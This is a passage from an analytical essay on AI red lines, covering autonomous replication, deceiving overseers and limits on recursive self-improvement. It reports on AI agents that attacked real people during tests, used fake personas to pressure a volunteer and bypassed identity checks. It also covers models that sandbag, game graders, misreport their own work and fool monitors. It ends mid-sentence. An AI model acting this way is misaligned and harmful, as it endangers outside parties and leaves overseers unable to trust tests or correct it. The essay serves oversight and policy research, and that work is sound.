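The fourth incident involved an early version of Opus 4.6 and happened in January, so it went unnoticed for about seven months. None of the models copied itself or pursued a goal beyond its assigned task, so the incidents crossed a red line on cyberattacks rather than one on replication. But the models used skills that replication also requires, against people who had never agreed to take part.

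Anthropic at first considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because Claude appeared to believe that everything it encountered was simulated. Anthropic later withdrew this explanation. Its researchers reran Mythos 5 from points midway through the incident and edited the evidence it saw. The model was more likely to acknowledge possible harm when there were stronger signs that the internet was real, but it mostly kept attacking and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now attributes the behavior to recklessness and to biased reasoning, in which the model interprets evidence in whatever way lets it continue. The research model's restraint was partly luck, since it kept going in most reruns.

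AISI had a similar experience in the same month. Its *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of a hacking exercise in which AISI had deliberately allowed internet access. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organizations. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. In the worst case, an agent invented several people to pressure a volunteer into accepting malicious code, but the volunteer refused.

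These tests lacked the ordinary precaution of isolating a dangerous system while working on it. Anthropic believes that none of its incidents would have happened if the test machines had been cut off from the internet as intended.

### Training a model not to replicate

Since the ability to replicate autonomously is now widespread, enforcement has to work on models that have it. The most direct approach is to train models to refuse. In Palisade's tests, refusals cut GPT-5.4's success rate from 33 to 15 percent, but they were erratic. Qwen3.5-122B refused 62 percent of the time when attacking the first server, never when attacking the second, and 78 percent of the time at the third stage. Presenting the task as a contest or a safety test sometimes overcame the refusals.

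Anthropic has some evidence that its models are improving on harmful acts that nobody requested. In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time, compared with roughly 30 percent for the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. Adding more alignment training also reduced biased reasoning on a separate test. The simulation was built to provoke bad behavior, so the 30 percent rate is weak evidence about ordinary use, but it is still far above the zero that "never" requires. New models also do not always improve on earlier ones. In September AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models.

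### Guarding the weights

Keeping a model away from its own weights takes nothing away from users, because no customer needs an agent with that access. The controls Anthropic described in 2024 include requiring several people to approve access to the weights, making that access temporary, and planting fake weights to detect intruders. RepliBench modestly supports such measures, since models from early 2025 struggled to get weights past the more realistic defenses. Those models are now old, and companies publish little about how well their security holds up against their newest models.

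The size of model files also makes unauthorized copying easier to detect. Palisade's larger Qwen model was about 119 gigabytes. If a hypothetical frontier model took up 1,000 gigabytes and its servers could send out only 10 gigabytes a day, which is still a great deal of text, copying out the whole model would take 100 days. That would give monitors plenty of time to notice.

Capable AI agents increasingly work inside the companies that develop them, which weakens security as a safeguard against autonomous replication. In May 2025, Anthropic narrowed its ASL-3 security standard so that the standard no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders. Anthropic had human employees in mind, but an AI agent that writes much of a laboratory's code and has broad access to its systems would pose a similar problem.

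Guarding the weights does not prevent open-weight models from replicating. In some of Palisade's runs, the agent downloaded the weights from Hugging Face instead of transferring them from its own machine.

### Identity checks

A copy needs a computer to run on, and the cheapest suitable one in Palisade's test rents for $1 to $2 an hour, or about $9,000 to $18,000 a year. To rent it, an agent has to get the money and open an account. Cloud providers could make this harder by checking the identity of anyone who rents powerful processors. The main drawback is that honest customers would also have to show documents and wait for approval.

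In RepliBench, every model failed a simple identity check that asked for a selfie and a matching identity card. AISI expected this barrier to weaken as image generators improved, and it may well have. In the more recent Mythos 5 incident, the model needed an email address, but registering one required a phone number. It tried and failed to find money for a number, then found a free email service with looser rules and continued. The phone check worked, but the model could bypass it through a single lax provider, so cloud providers would probably need to adopt a common standard.

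Identity checks also don't stop agents that, like Palisade's, break into computers instead of renting them. Stopping such agents depends on ordinary security on the relatively few exposed servers that have suitable processors.

### Detection and shutdown

Replication leaves traces, such as large file transfers and sudden heavy use of processors. But companies that work with AI move large models every day, and Air and colleagues found that their agents used several ways of transferring and setting up the copies. Each replication took 30 to 60 minutes, while they cite a median of 10 days for companies to detect an intrusion.

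The arithmetic resembles that of an epidemic. If each copy makes n attempts before somebody shuts it down, and each attempt succeeds with probability q, then it produces on average

R = n × q

new copies. Below 1 the chain dies out, and above 1 it tends to grow. In Palisade's three-stage trials, q was 6 percent at the last stage when the model didn't refuse. At one attempt an hour, a copy that survives for 10 days makes 240 attempts and produces about 14 others. If defenders shut each copy down within 10 hours, R is 0.6, and one escaped system leads to an average of 1/(1 − 0.6) = 2.5 systems in all, including the original. With a success rate of 33 percent, they would have only about three hours. Real targets are harder to find and to enter than Palisade's, so q should be lower in practice, though it will rise as models improve.

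The incidents of 2026 suggest that shutting a system down is easier than noticing its unsanctioned activity. AISI stopped every run within about an hour of its first alert, but the activity had begun three days earlier. The two affected organizations that Anthropic managed to reach in July had not noticed the intrusions.

Monitoring that acts while the model works looks more promising. In Anthropic's tests on these incidents, its new blocking monitors reliably caught the behavior. Fable 5's cybersecurity classifiers would have blocked all three main incidents. A monitor that reviews the model's written reasoning afterward missed the Mythos 5 incident because it accepted the model's claims about being in a simulation.

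These monitors run on the developer's own systems. Once a copy is running on someone else's computer, the developer can no longer block what it does, and whoever controls that computer has to find it and turn it off.

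## Deceiving overseers

Deceiving overseers can undermine the tests and monitors that enforce all the other rules, whereas helping to build a weapon breaks only one. The monitor that accepted Mythos 5's statements without verifying them failed in this way.

In the formula for expected violations, deception makes s, the chance that a safeguard stops a violation, fall as the capability c rises. Suppose, with invented figures, that a clumsy model can carry out 50 percent of the forbidden acts it attempts, and that a monitor stops 99 percent of those. Five attempts in 1,000 then end in a violation. A more skilled model can carry out 90 percent, but the monitor stops only 80 percent of those because the model can also predict what the monitor will flag. Then 180 attempts in 1,000 end in a violation, which is 36 times as many, although c has less than doubled.

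Tests lose value too. A clean record of n tests suggests a violation rate below about 3/n only if the model behaves in tests as it does in real use. Suppose it recognizes a share a of the tests and always behaves well in those. Only the remaining tests provide evidence, and the upper bound rises to

3 / ((1 − a) × n)

If a model recognizes 99.9 percent of 30 million tests as tests, the bound is 1 in 10,000 instead of 1 in 10 million. Testers rarely know what fraction of tests a model recognizes, and this is especially hard to estimate when the model doesn't mention its suspicions.

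### What counts as deception

The IDAIS statement from Beijing forbids any system able to "consistently cause its designers or regulators to misunderstand" how likely or able it is to cross the other four red lines. This is much narrower than a ban on lying. A chatbot that flatters a user doesn't violate it, and a single lie to a developer probably doesn't either. But the wording doesn't require intent, so it might cover a model that behaves so erratically that testers misjudge it.

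A red line against deceiving overseers needs a definition of deception that excludes honest mistakes. Under one possible definition, a system deceives its overseers if it gives them a false belief, has information that contradicts the belief, and would have acted differently if the belief made no difference to the outcome. This excludes a model that misremembers a chemical's boiling point, because it has no better information to hide, and a model that plays a liar in a user's story, because it misleads nobody. Silence can count as deception, as can sandbagging (deliberately doing badly on a test).

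Testers can distinguish sandbagging from error by changing the consequences of a score. OpenAI's *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026) describes a question-and-answer test in which the company's o3 model learned that scoring above a certain threshold would block its release. In a second version, scoring below the threshold would block it. A model that didn't know the answers would do equally badly in both. During training, o3's reasoning about being tested increased significantly only in the version that penalized high scores. In that version, the released model took misaligned actions in 10.8 percent of samples, compared with 1.7 percent late in the training that preceded safety training.

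Lynch, Hughes and colleagues reported other clear cases in July 2026. In simulations, AI agents from several developers secretly changed code or mislabeled transcripts to influence later events. Mythos 5's conduct is harder to classify. Anthropic examined the model's internal signals and found that when the model took reckless actions for a user, it was aware that they were transgressive. This makes it unlikely that the actions were honest mistakes, but it doesn't show that the model was trying to mislead anyone.

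### Training against covert actions

The best-known attempt to reduce deception without reducing ability came in September 2025 from OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI models for scheming, the covert pursuit of goals their developers didn't intend. The researchers wrote a short set of principles against covert actions, such as withholding or distorting information that matters to the task. They trained o3 and a smaller model, o4-mini, to reason about these principles before acting, then tested the models in situations unlike those in training. The rate of covert actions fell from 13 to 0.4 percent for o3 and from 8.7 to 0.3 percent for o4-mini.

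A thirtyfold reduction is large, and the method was not meant to make the models worse at planning or understanding people. But at a rate of 0.4 percent, the models would still take 4,000 covert actions in a million situations as tempting as those in the tests.

The researchers could not rule out that some of the reduction also came from the models' awareness of being tested, and they could not say how much. The models' written reasoning often mentioned that a situation looked like a test. When the researchers altered that reasoning, awareness of being tested made covert actions less common, and its absence made them more common.

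OpenAI later looked for the source of this awareness. During the capability-only part of o3's training, the share of alignment tests that the model labeled as alignment tests rose from 2 to 20.6 percent, although that training included no such tests. Metagaming, the researchers' term for any reasoning about grading or oversight that goes beyond the scenario itself, also became more common on difficult engineering tasks. It rose even in a test where the length of the reasoning stayed about the same, so longer reasoning doesn't explain the increase.

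Another of their results shows that a good score can be ambiguous. In a test that pressed o3 to falsify safety records, the model misbehaved 95.2 percent of the time late in its capability training, but the released version did so only 0.7 percent of the time. Visible metagaming fell from 54.9 to 2.7 percent. The later training may have taught o3 to behave well for good reasons, or to stop writing down its thoughts about the grader. The researchers were still working on a way to distinguish these possibilities. On an impossible programming task, by contrast, metagaming hardly fell, from 62.1 to 58.3 percent.

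Metagaming doesn't always improve behavior, either. In many of the tests where it was common, o3 still misbehaved at a high rate. A model can detect that it is being graded but incorrectly predict what the grader wants.

### Siding with the grader

Most advanced models learn partly through reinforcement learning, in which an automatic grader scores their answers and training makes high-scoring behavior more common. A model might learn to do what its developers intended or whatever seems likely to score well. The behavior is the same in both cases as long as the grader rewards the right things.

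Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, found a way to separate the two. They took versions of o3 saved at different stages of a training run that included no safety training, and trained two copies of each on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and internal memos. One copy's documents described a grader that rewarded finishing the task at all costs and an OpenAI leadership that demanded honesty. The other copy's documents reversed these preferences.

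Each copy then had to promise a supervisor not to use an editing tool that it needed to finish a programming task. The table shows how often each copy broke the promise.

| Version of o3 | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

An examiner who tested both versions only with a grader known to reward honesty would have judged the late version more honest. But the late version's honesty depended far more on what it believed the grader wanted. The same pattern appeared in the test about falsifying records.

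The researchers changed the models' beliefs through training because stating the grader's preference in the prompt would have looked suspicious. When they tried stating it, some models suspected a trap. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, for instance, chose the users' preference over the grader's because it thought the contrast between them was a test.

To check the method, Højmark and colleagues also trained models to please one known party (the grader, the user or OpenAI's leadership). On short programming tasks, the method identified the right party every time. On three other sets of tasks, it wrongly suggested that the user-pleasing model leaned slightly toward the grader, perhaps because the underlying model already leaned that way.

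The finding may not apply to every model. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) reports that a researcher on a training course tried the same experiment on Olmo 3, an open model whose developers publish versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. The o3 versions had also had no safety training, so the 87 percent figure is weak evidence of how often a released model lies.

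The same study gives a reason to doubt that safety training would fully solve the problem. Developers usually train against misbehavior when they find it, but if the model is trying to please graders, this may only correct its beliefs about what graders check. Højmark and colleagues point out that the benefits of the 2025 anti-scheming training carried over to new situations much less well if the model had been thinking more about its graders while it was being trained.

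### Why varied training might make it worse

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., 2026) offers a mathematical framework for measuring which pressures in reinforcement learning make a trait more common. It predicts that, for the same amount of computing power, more varied training favors strategies that work in many settings, such as seeking reward. *Physics of RL* had earlier reached a similar hypothesis using a toy model, in which enough variety allowed reward-seeking to become dominant even if it started very rare.

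Training on a wider variety of tasks can favor the general habit of working out what the grader wants over tricks that work on only one kind of task. As a simplified example, suppose a developer has enough computing power for 10,000 training attempts, split evenly among the kinds of task. With 10 kinds, a trick that works on only one of them gets about 1,000 chances to earn a reward. With 1,000 kinds, it gets about 10. The general habit can earn a reward on all 10,000 attempts in either case.

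Developers vary the training because they want general-purpose models. If the prediction holds at the scale of frontier models, the training that makes a model widely useful may also make it more inclined to please graders. Developers would then have to counteract that inclination as they made models more capable.

Some models also reason about their training. In *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior*, Højmark and Newman (2026) describe an open-weight Chinese model that occasionally considered, without prompting, whether training would turn a bad action into a habit. In their examples, the model seemed to be protecting goals it thought its developers shared. A model with other goals could use the same reasoning to behave well until training ended.

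### Test awareness in the newest models

Anthropic's 2026 system cards report that its models often show awareness of being tested. In June, Anthropic said that Claude Sonnet 5 mentioned significantly more often than earlier models that it was being tested. It also found that Mythos 5 did not always say so when it was aware of a test, so testers who search only the written reasoning will miss some of this awareness.

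The company has since used tools that read a model's internal signals. An AI judge scores each transcript from 1 to 10, and a score of 6 or more means that awareness of a test affected a particular choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that 43 percent of transcripts scored 6 or more for Claude Mythos 5.2, compared with 36 percent for Opus 5.5, 35 percent for Mythos 5.1 and 32 percent for Opus 5. As cheema complains, the card gives little idea of whether awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much.

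A small outside experiment suggests that the effect can be large. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave models a task with an obvious way to cheat, then added one line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring how agents behave. The cheating rate fell from 34 to 7 percent for Claude Fable 5.2, but only from 57 to 53 percent for Fable 5.1. The experiment took a couple of days and covered one task, and peralice calls it very tentative. If the figures are typical, though, a developer who used an obvious test would underestimate Fable 5.2's cheating by a factor of about five.

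Fable 5.2 also cheated less than other models across the whole benchmark, in about 10 percent of runs compared with about 30 percent for Opus 5.5. At first its rate seemed even lower, because a human reviewer thought the automatic graders had wrongly marked some of its runs as cheating. A closer look showed that the model's account of its work gave slightly different numbers from the ones in its code. The stakes were trivial, but the false account had briefly misled the reviewer.

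### Whether a developer could remove the ability

According to one argument, developers can control only a model's propensity to deceive, because its ability to deceive comes from skills that people want. To deceive someone, a model has to predict what they will believe and plan around it. A tutor uses the same skill to work out why a student is confused.

OpenAI's findings support this. Metagaming increased during training that aimed only to improve capability, and the researchers believe it is a kind of "convergently useful reasoning". A model that asks what hidden tests its code will have to pass may be starting to game them, but a careful programmer would ask the same question, so no data filter could separate gaming from careful work.

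The argument is weaker for some more specialized skills. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) assesses Mythos Preview for keeping secrets and for opaque reasoning, which leaves no readable trace. Few customers need a model that can keep a plan out of its written reasoning. A developer could avoid designs that let models reason without words, though its models might be slower. This would restrict capabilities, but it would hurt users much less than removing the ability to plan.

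Training for good conduct also seems to improve behavior in situations the training didn't cover. OpenAI reports that rewarding traits such as truthfulness in realistic conversations improved behavior on tests unlike the training, and that the gains persisted when people tried to provoke bad behavior. This is encouraging for anyone who wants to avoid restricting capabilities, but here again the models might have recognized that they were being tested.

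### Whether anyone can verify the propensity

The opposing argument starts from this weakness. An honest model and one that behaves well only to pass tests will act identically whenever they detect a test, so neither more tests of the same kind nor more computing power for testing will distinguish them. If nobody can verify a propensity, regulators have to act on capability and should treat a system that could deceive them as though it would.

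This seems right for tests that a model recognizes, but testers have other evidence. Højmark and colleagues' method gives the model no suspicious prompt to notice. Internal signals can reveal awareness that a model doesn't mention, as they did for Claude Opus 4.8 in about 5 percent of sampled training episodes. Developers can also search records of real work, although a model may behave well there too if it expects someone to read them.

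None of this evidence could establish a rate as low as one in 10 million. Gathering it also requires access that regulators seldom have. To measure just preferences about programming style, Højmark and colleagues needed 36 specially trained copies of each version of o3, which outsiders could not have made without OpenAI's help.

Capability tests have a similar flaw, because a model that recognizes a test could deliberately underperform and appear harmless. But an ability is probably harder to hide than a propensity. A model can't easily pretend to lack a skill it uses for paying customers. Developers can also train a model directly on the task being tested, which tends to bring out what it can do. And they can start with a model too weak to fake its results, then watch for breaks in the trend as later models improve.

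Acting on capability alone would restrict every strong model, including honest ones. That might be reasonable for a model with broad access to the systems that train its successors, where a single successful deception could do lasting harm. It would be far out of proportion to the risk for a customer-service assistant whose worst lie would lead to a refund.

### Inability as a safety case

Developers have so far measured whether a model is good enough at deception to do serious harm. If it isn't, they base the safety case mainly on that inability while they work on better evidence about the model's propensity to deceive. This approach doesn't require removing any capability, so users lose nothing while the safety case holds.

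In its pilot report on Claude Opus 4, Anthropic (2025) argued that evidence of this kind gave strong reassurance about harms that would require long, reliable and hidden work, but less about harms from a single act. If a scheme has k independent steps and the model completes each one undetected with probability r, the whole scheme succeeds with probability rᵏ, which falls as k grows.

| Success at each step | 1 step | 10 steps | 50 steps |
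|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90% | 35% | 0.5% |
| 99% | 99% | 90% | 61% |
| 99.9% | 99.9% | 99% | 95% |

A model that gets each step right 90 percent of the time will almost always fail at a 50-step deceptive scheme, but at 99 percent it will usually succeed. A fairly modest improvement in reliability can therefore invalidate a safety case based on the model's inability to carry out long schemes. The model's unreliability gives almost no protection against single lies, even before that improvement.

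Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* of February 2026 claimed that Claude Opus 4.6 could not undermine the company's assessment of its alignment, partly because it was unreliable on complex tasks. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) claimed only that its models were "unlikely to have strong covert capabilities", meaning the ability to undermine oversight on purpose. It listed several ways this could be wrong, including undetected test awareness and abilities that change suddenly as models grow. In September, Anthropic described the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as "low rather than very low", citing greater uncertainty after the incidents in its cybersecurity tests.

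According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the company's report, Anthropic's best task-based tests of automated AI research are saturated, meaning models score near the top. A saturated test can still confirm that a model has an ability, but it can't show that a stronger model lacks one. These tests measure research skill rather than deception, though much of the same planning and reliability would help a model sabotage research.

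How long models remain unable to carry out long schemes depends on how fast their reliability improves. Going from 90 to 99 percent reliability per step means cutting errors tenfold, or halving them about 3.3 times. That takes about 13 months if errors halve every four months, and a little over two years if they halve every eight. Nobody has published such a rate for covert work, but progress in related skills has been fast. *On Testifying on Misaligned AI in the U.S. Senate* (Hobbhahn, 2026) notes that Claude could speed up the code for training a small model threefold in May 2025 and 52-fold in April 2026. The argument that the strongest models can't carry out long schemes will probably hold for only months, or perhaps a year or two. It could hold for much longer for weaker models with narrow jobs.

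Better evidence would have to include more than the finished model's answers. Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) lists four claims a developer should be able to make with confidence: that training did not reward subverting the developer's controls, that strong tests found no propensity to subvert them, that no model tried to subvert them while working inside the company, and that monitors would detect a model's reasoning about doing so. Only the claim about strong tests depends directly on how a model behaves when it may recognize a test.

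Checking the other claims requires access to training and to the company's internal use of its models. In November 2026, Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* announced that six of its staff would spend four months inside OpenAI examining all four areas, with the right to publish the conditions and limits of their work. If models become able to deceive their overseers before such checks are reliable, a developer who can't verify a model's propensity to deceive could respect this red line only by restricting the model's access to sensitive work or not building it.

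## Recursive self-improvement and limits on training

The most sensitive work a company can give an AI model is developing its successor. In recursive self-improvement, AI systems do the research that produces better ones, and each generation speeds up the development of the next. A model that deceived its overseers during this work could pass its faults on to later models, and even an honest one might produce successors faster than people could test them. Field (2026), who interviewed 25 AI researchers for *What to Do When AI Builds Its Own Successor*, reports that the leading companies increasingly treat improving AI's programming and research abilities as a top priority.

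A ban on recursive self-improvement is very close to a capability restriction, because the banned activity produces more capable AI. A company that stops its model from helping with pathogens can still sell everything else the model does, whereas a company that stops using AI to build better AI gets the better models later or not at all. However, the ban takes nothing away from existing models, and human researchers could still improve them.

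### What campaigners and governments asked for

On September 24, 2026, the organizers of the Global Call for AI Red Lines joined AI Safety Connect, a group that holds events on AI safety for diplomats, in urging governments to limit recursive self-improvement "until it can be done safely". Twenty-two organizations had signed by September 28. The organizers argue that AI already advances faster than institutions can respond. Companies now set their own limits on self-improvement and judge whether they have reached them. AI Safety Connect and its partners want governments to use those limits to establish a common threshold that independent experts can verify, but don't propose where it should be.

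The September proposal goes further than the 2024 list from Beijing, which forbids a system to improve itself "without explicit human approval and assistance". A company whose staff approve each step complies with that rule, however much of the work AI does. The September proposal would also require developers to show an independent authority that their most capable systems, including those used only by their own staff, meet safety requirements. This matters because a self-improvement loop would run inside a company before the company released anything.

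Three days earlier, 22 leaders from 20 countries and the European Commission had signed *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), which Finland's president published. They want companies to adopt safety protocols with mandatory testing before deployment, and governments to coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents. They also want UN members to explore an international institution that could "convene states when capability thresholds are crossed". The leaders don't mention self-improvement or limits on training, and they don't say what states should do once convened.

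Neither the United States nor China was among these first signers. Global Times reports that President Trump told the General Assembly the same week, "We're going to encourage it, not rein it in." The campaigners still welcomed the leaders' call and asked more governments to join it. In *We must pressure AI companies*, a reply from the Future of Life Institute, Brakel (2026) called the week's proposals "excellent first steps". He wanted countries to press companies to limit self-improvement immediately, as the UN human rights chief, Volker Türk, had urged.

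According to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026), OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told a Security Council meeting that companies should not build systems without strong evidence that people can align, monitor and control them. Taken literally, this is stricter than the leaders' call for mandatory testing, because it applies before a model is built rather than only before it is deployed. Dario Amodei of Anthropic warned the same meeting that capabilities might accelerate beyond developers' control, but his example of a narrow agreement that every country could support was a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons.

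### Where ordinary help ends

Programmers have used AI to write code for years, and few people would call that recursive self-improvement. The other extreme is a loop in which AI systems choose the research questions, run the experiments and train the next model without people. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Recursive Self Improvement Initiative* describes a gradual transition made up of many compounding improvements. The institute finds no consensus on which signals should trigger closer monitoring or a pause.

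Anthropic's figures show how hard it is to tell where recursive self-improvement begins. By May 2026, Claude was writing 80 percent of the code the company added to its products and systems. *RSI Is the New AGI* puts the share at less than 5 percent before the company previewed its coding tool, Claude Code, and reports that code output per person had since risen eightfold. Stuff notes that Anthropic nevertheless said of recursive self-improvement that "we are not there yet".

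Both can be true, because writing code is only part of research. If AI does a fraction f of the work s times as fast, and people do the rest at their old pace, the whole project speeds up by a factor of

1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

If programming is half the work of research and AI makes programming eight times as fast, research as a whole goes only 1.8 times as fast. If AI makes 95 percent of the work eight times as fast, research goes 5.9 times as fast. There is no obvious point between these two cases at which AI goes from helping with research to automating it.

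Even full automation might not produce a self-sustaining loop, since improvements tend to get harder to find. Suppose each round of research yields k times as much improvement as the round before, with no extra people or chips. If the first round adds 10 points on some scale and k is 0.5, later rounds add 5, then 2.5, and the total never exceeds 20. If k is 1.1, later rounds add 11, then 12.1, and progress accelerates until something such as a chip shortage stops it. Nobody knows k for frontier models. A regulator could probably estimate it only after watching several rounds, and by then it might be too late to intervene.

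Regulators could instead limit how the work is done, for example by requiring a person to choose each experiment. But people who approve hundreds of proposals from an AI each day may stop reading them carefully. The company would then formally comply with the rule while the AI chose the experiments.

### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar took a much broader approach in the bill they announced on September 3, 2026 and unveiled on September 23. It would permanently ban superintelligent AI and pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency had rules and a process for reviewing models. Individuals who broke the law could face up to 20 years in prison, and companies what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty".

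Sanders and Casar's summary of *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* defines superintelligence by capability. The definition covers a system that shows "capabilities that match or exceed human cognitive performance" across a broad range of tasks, or could easily be modified to do so, as well as a system able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. A model with either ability would be illegal even if it had never done anything harmful.

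The bill would also outlaw systems with certain "precursor" traits. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) objects that, by the sponsors' own account, AI already in use has these traits. The main definition could also cover current AI, because the summary doesn't specify which humans a system must match, or on how many tasks. Current models arguably match an average adult on a broad range of written tasks, though not the best specialist on each one.

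Supporters could reply that if today's models already show warning signs, a law that exempted those models would come too late. This is a fair argument for a pause but a weaker one for a permanent ban backed by prison sentences, since developers would need to know in advance which systems were illegal.

The new agency would also supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, such as the ability to carry out unauthorized cyberattacks. Removing that ability would be difficult because hacking draws on many of the same skills as ordinary programming.

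In *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Marcus (2026) supports an AI agency and could accept a temporary pause, perhaps of several years, but opposes a permanent ban by one country. The bill's sponsors partly address this objection by making international agreements an aim of US policy. But American developers would still have to stop first and hope that others followed.

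In November, Casar called a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement a priority for the next Congress, according to Reason. Such a ban could leave current products on the market and would address the process that worries many researchers most. But legislators would have to define how much AI help makes ordinary research count as self-improvement. The broader bill doesn't need that definition because it would stop advanced development regardless of how it is done.

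*Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) reported that employees of several leading AI companies supported the original bill but that it was unlikely to pass in a Republican Congress. Democrats take control of both houses in January 2027, which makes some kind of AI law more likely, but President Trump would still have to sign it or Congress would have to override his veto.

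### A treaty with numbers

The most detailed proposal for limiting training is a draft treaty published in November 2025 by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that has long warned that AI could cause human extinction. The United States and China would lead the treaty, and either could veto changes to it.

| Activity | Rule in the draft treaty |
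|---|---|
| Training a new model with more than 10²⁴ operations | Forbidden |
| Further training of an older model with more than 10²³ operations | Forbidden |
| Training above 10²² operations but within those caps | Needs approval from US and Chinese inspectors, who see the code and data |
| Training with less than 10²² operations | No approval or monitoring |
| Owning a cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips | Allowed only in declared facilities that inspectors monitor |

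The limit on chips makes it impractical to evade the limits on training. At realistic efficiency, 16 H100s perform about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations a second. They would reach 10²² operations in about a week but need two years to reach 10²⁴. Sixteen H100s cost around $500,000 in 2025, so the chip limit would affect few hobbyists.

The caps are low. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from late 2024, took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations to train, and Scher and colleagues count between 50 and 100 models that had exceeded 10²⁴ by mid-2025. People could keep using those models, many of which anyone can download, but could not train them much further. The treaty's technical body could permit larger runs for purposes it considered safe, such as medical technology or self-driving cars.

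A cap on computing power would gradually stop working if research continued. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better methods cut the computing power needed for a given level of ability to a third each year. At that rate, a developer could match DeepSeek-V3 within the cap after one year, and after three years 10²⁴ operations would achieve what took 2.7 × 10²⁵ at the start. If AI systems did the research and made progress ten times as fast, each threefold gain would take about five weeks.

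The treaty would therefore restrict research too. Governments would ban or closely monitor work on:

- training methods that make general-purpose AI much more capable, or much cheaper to develop
- ways to spread training across unmonitored computers
- better AI chips and ways of making them

Research on particular applications, such as drug discovery or climate models, would remain legal. The research restrictions would apply whether people or AI systems did the work, so they would prevent a self-improvement loop more directly than the computing cap would. They are also harder to define, because a more efficient way to train a medical model might work just as well for a general-purpose one.

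### Why the treaty limits training

Scher and colleagues would have preferred to limit models by their capabilities. They chose to limit computing power instead because nobody can confidently predict a model's capabilities before training, but inspectors can add up the operations in advance. A limit on behavior would apply even later, because nobody can observe what a model does until it exists.

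They also want to stop before anyone trains a dangerous model. Once such a model exists, governments have to control everyone who runs it as well as everyone who trains a new one. Tracking chips to check whether somebody is training a large model is much easier than checking that an existing model isn't doing forbidden research.

This reasoning depended on what models could do at the time. In August 2025, Scher and colleagues judged that existing AI systems did not obviously seem capable enough to advance the creation of superintelligence through their own work. That judgment is now doubtful, since Claude writes most of Anthropic's new code. By the treaty's own logic, an agreement signed today would probably have to support its limits on training with a ban on some of what existing models do inside AI companies.

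### Companies' promises to halt

Companies could also stop voluntarily. In the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI promises to halt development if a model reaches the "Critical" level for certain risks, including self-improvement. A model reaches that level for self-improvement if it amounts to a superhuman research scientist, or if it produces a new generation of models in a fifth of the time this took in 2024 and keeps up that pace for several months.

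The second test would confirm a loop only after it had run for some time. Three months of research at five times the 2024 pace would produce 15 months of progress, measured at the 2024 pace, before the halt began. The first test could give an earlier warning, but someone at OpenAI would have to decide when a model had become superhuman at research, and models' uneven results make that a matter of judgment.

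Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitments to pause in February 2026, in the same policy revision that removed replication from its thresholds. It argued that if one developer paused while others continued, the least careful companies would set the pace and the developer that paused would no longer be able to do safety research at the frontier. In June the company warned about AI self-improvement and urged AI companies to consider slowing down or pausing, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Anthropic warns of AI self-improvement risks, considers a pause* (2026). These positions are consistent if Anthropic would pause only when its competitors did too.

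Critics think Anthropic is contributing to the race it warns about. In November the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, organized a statement that called the company "not a safe AI company" and accused it of racing to build self-improving AI first. The organizers cited the February decision as evidence.

Anthropic's argument has some merit. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that a pause by the United States alone might gain only about six months before a Chinese company caught up, and a pause by a single American company would gain less. But a promise to stop only matters when stopping would hurt the company. If a company can withdraw the promise because competitors are close behind, regulators and the public cannot rely on it in a race.

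Other companies' promises were never very firm. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) scored 12 companies' policies against 65 criteria drawn largely from other high-risk industries. The median score was 18 percent, and Anthropic's was the highest at 34 percent. Most companies used phrases such as "may consider" for major steps like pausing development, and it was unclear who would make the final decision. Several companies measured risk relative to their competitors, which could let standards fall across the industry. The study predates Anthropic's change and scored only written policies, so it doesn't show what companies would do.

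### What a cap would cost

The draft treaty would let people keep using existing AI, so they would mainly lose the benefits of models that were never built. Anthropic had announced the discovery of a molecular machine that might lead to a new kind of gene therapy, and Amodei described it at the UN. If the treaty had taken effect in November 2025, it would presumably have stopped anyone from training the models behind that discovery. Exemptions for medical technology might have allowed some specialized tools, but probably not general-purpose agents.

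There seems to be no good estimate of the total cost. Scher and colleagues acknowledge losses to industry and financial markets but don't quantify them, and Sanders and Casar give no figure in their summary. An economist would have to guess what the missing models could have done, how much of that people could have achieved by using existing models better, and how long the cap would last. The hundreds of billions of dollars companies have invested in data centers are a poor substitute, because they reflect expected profits rather than public benefits, and the chips could still run older models.

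The usual reply is that a catastrophe would cost far more. Scher and colleagues argue that even a 10 percent chance of extinction is unacceptable, since governments take strict precautions against risks that are hundreds of times less likely and would kill far fewer people. This can be compared with the cost of a cap:

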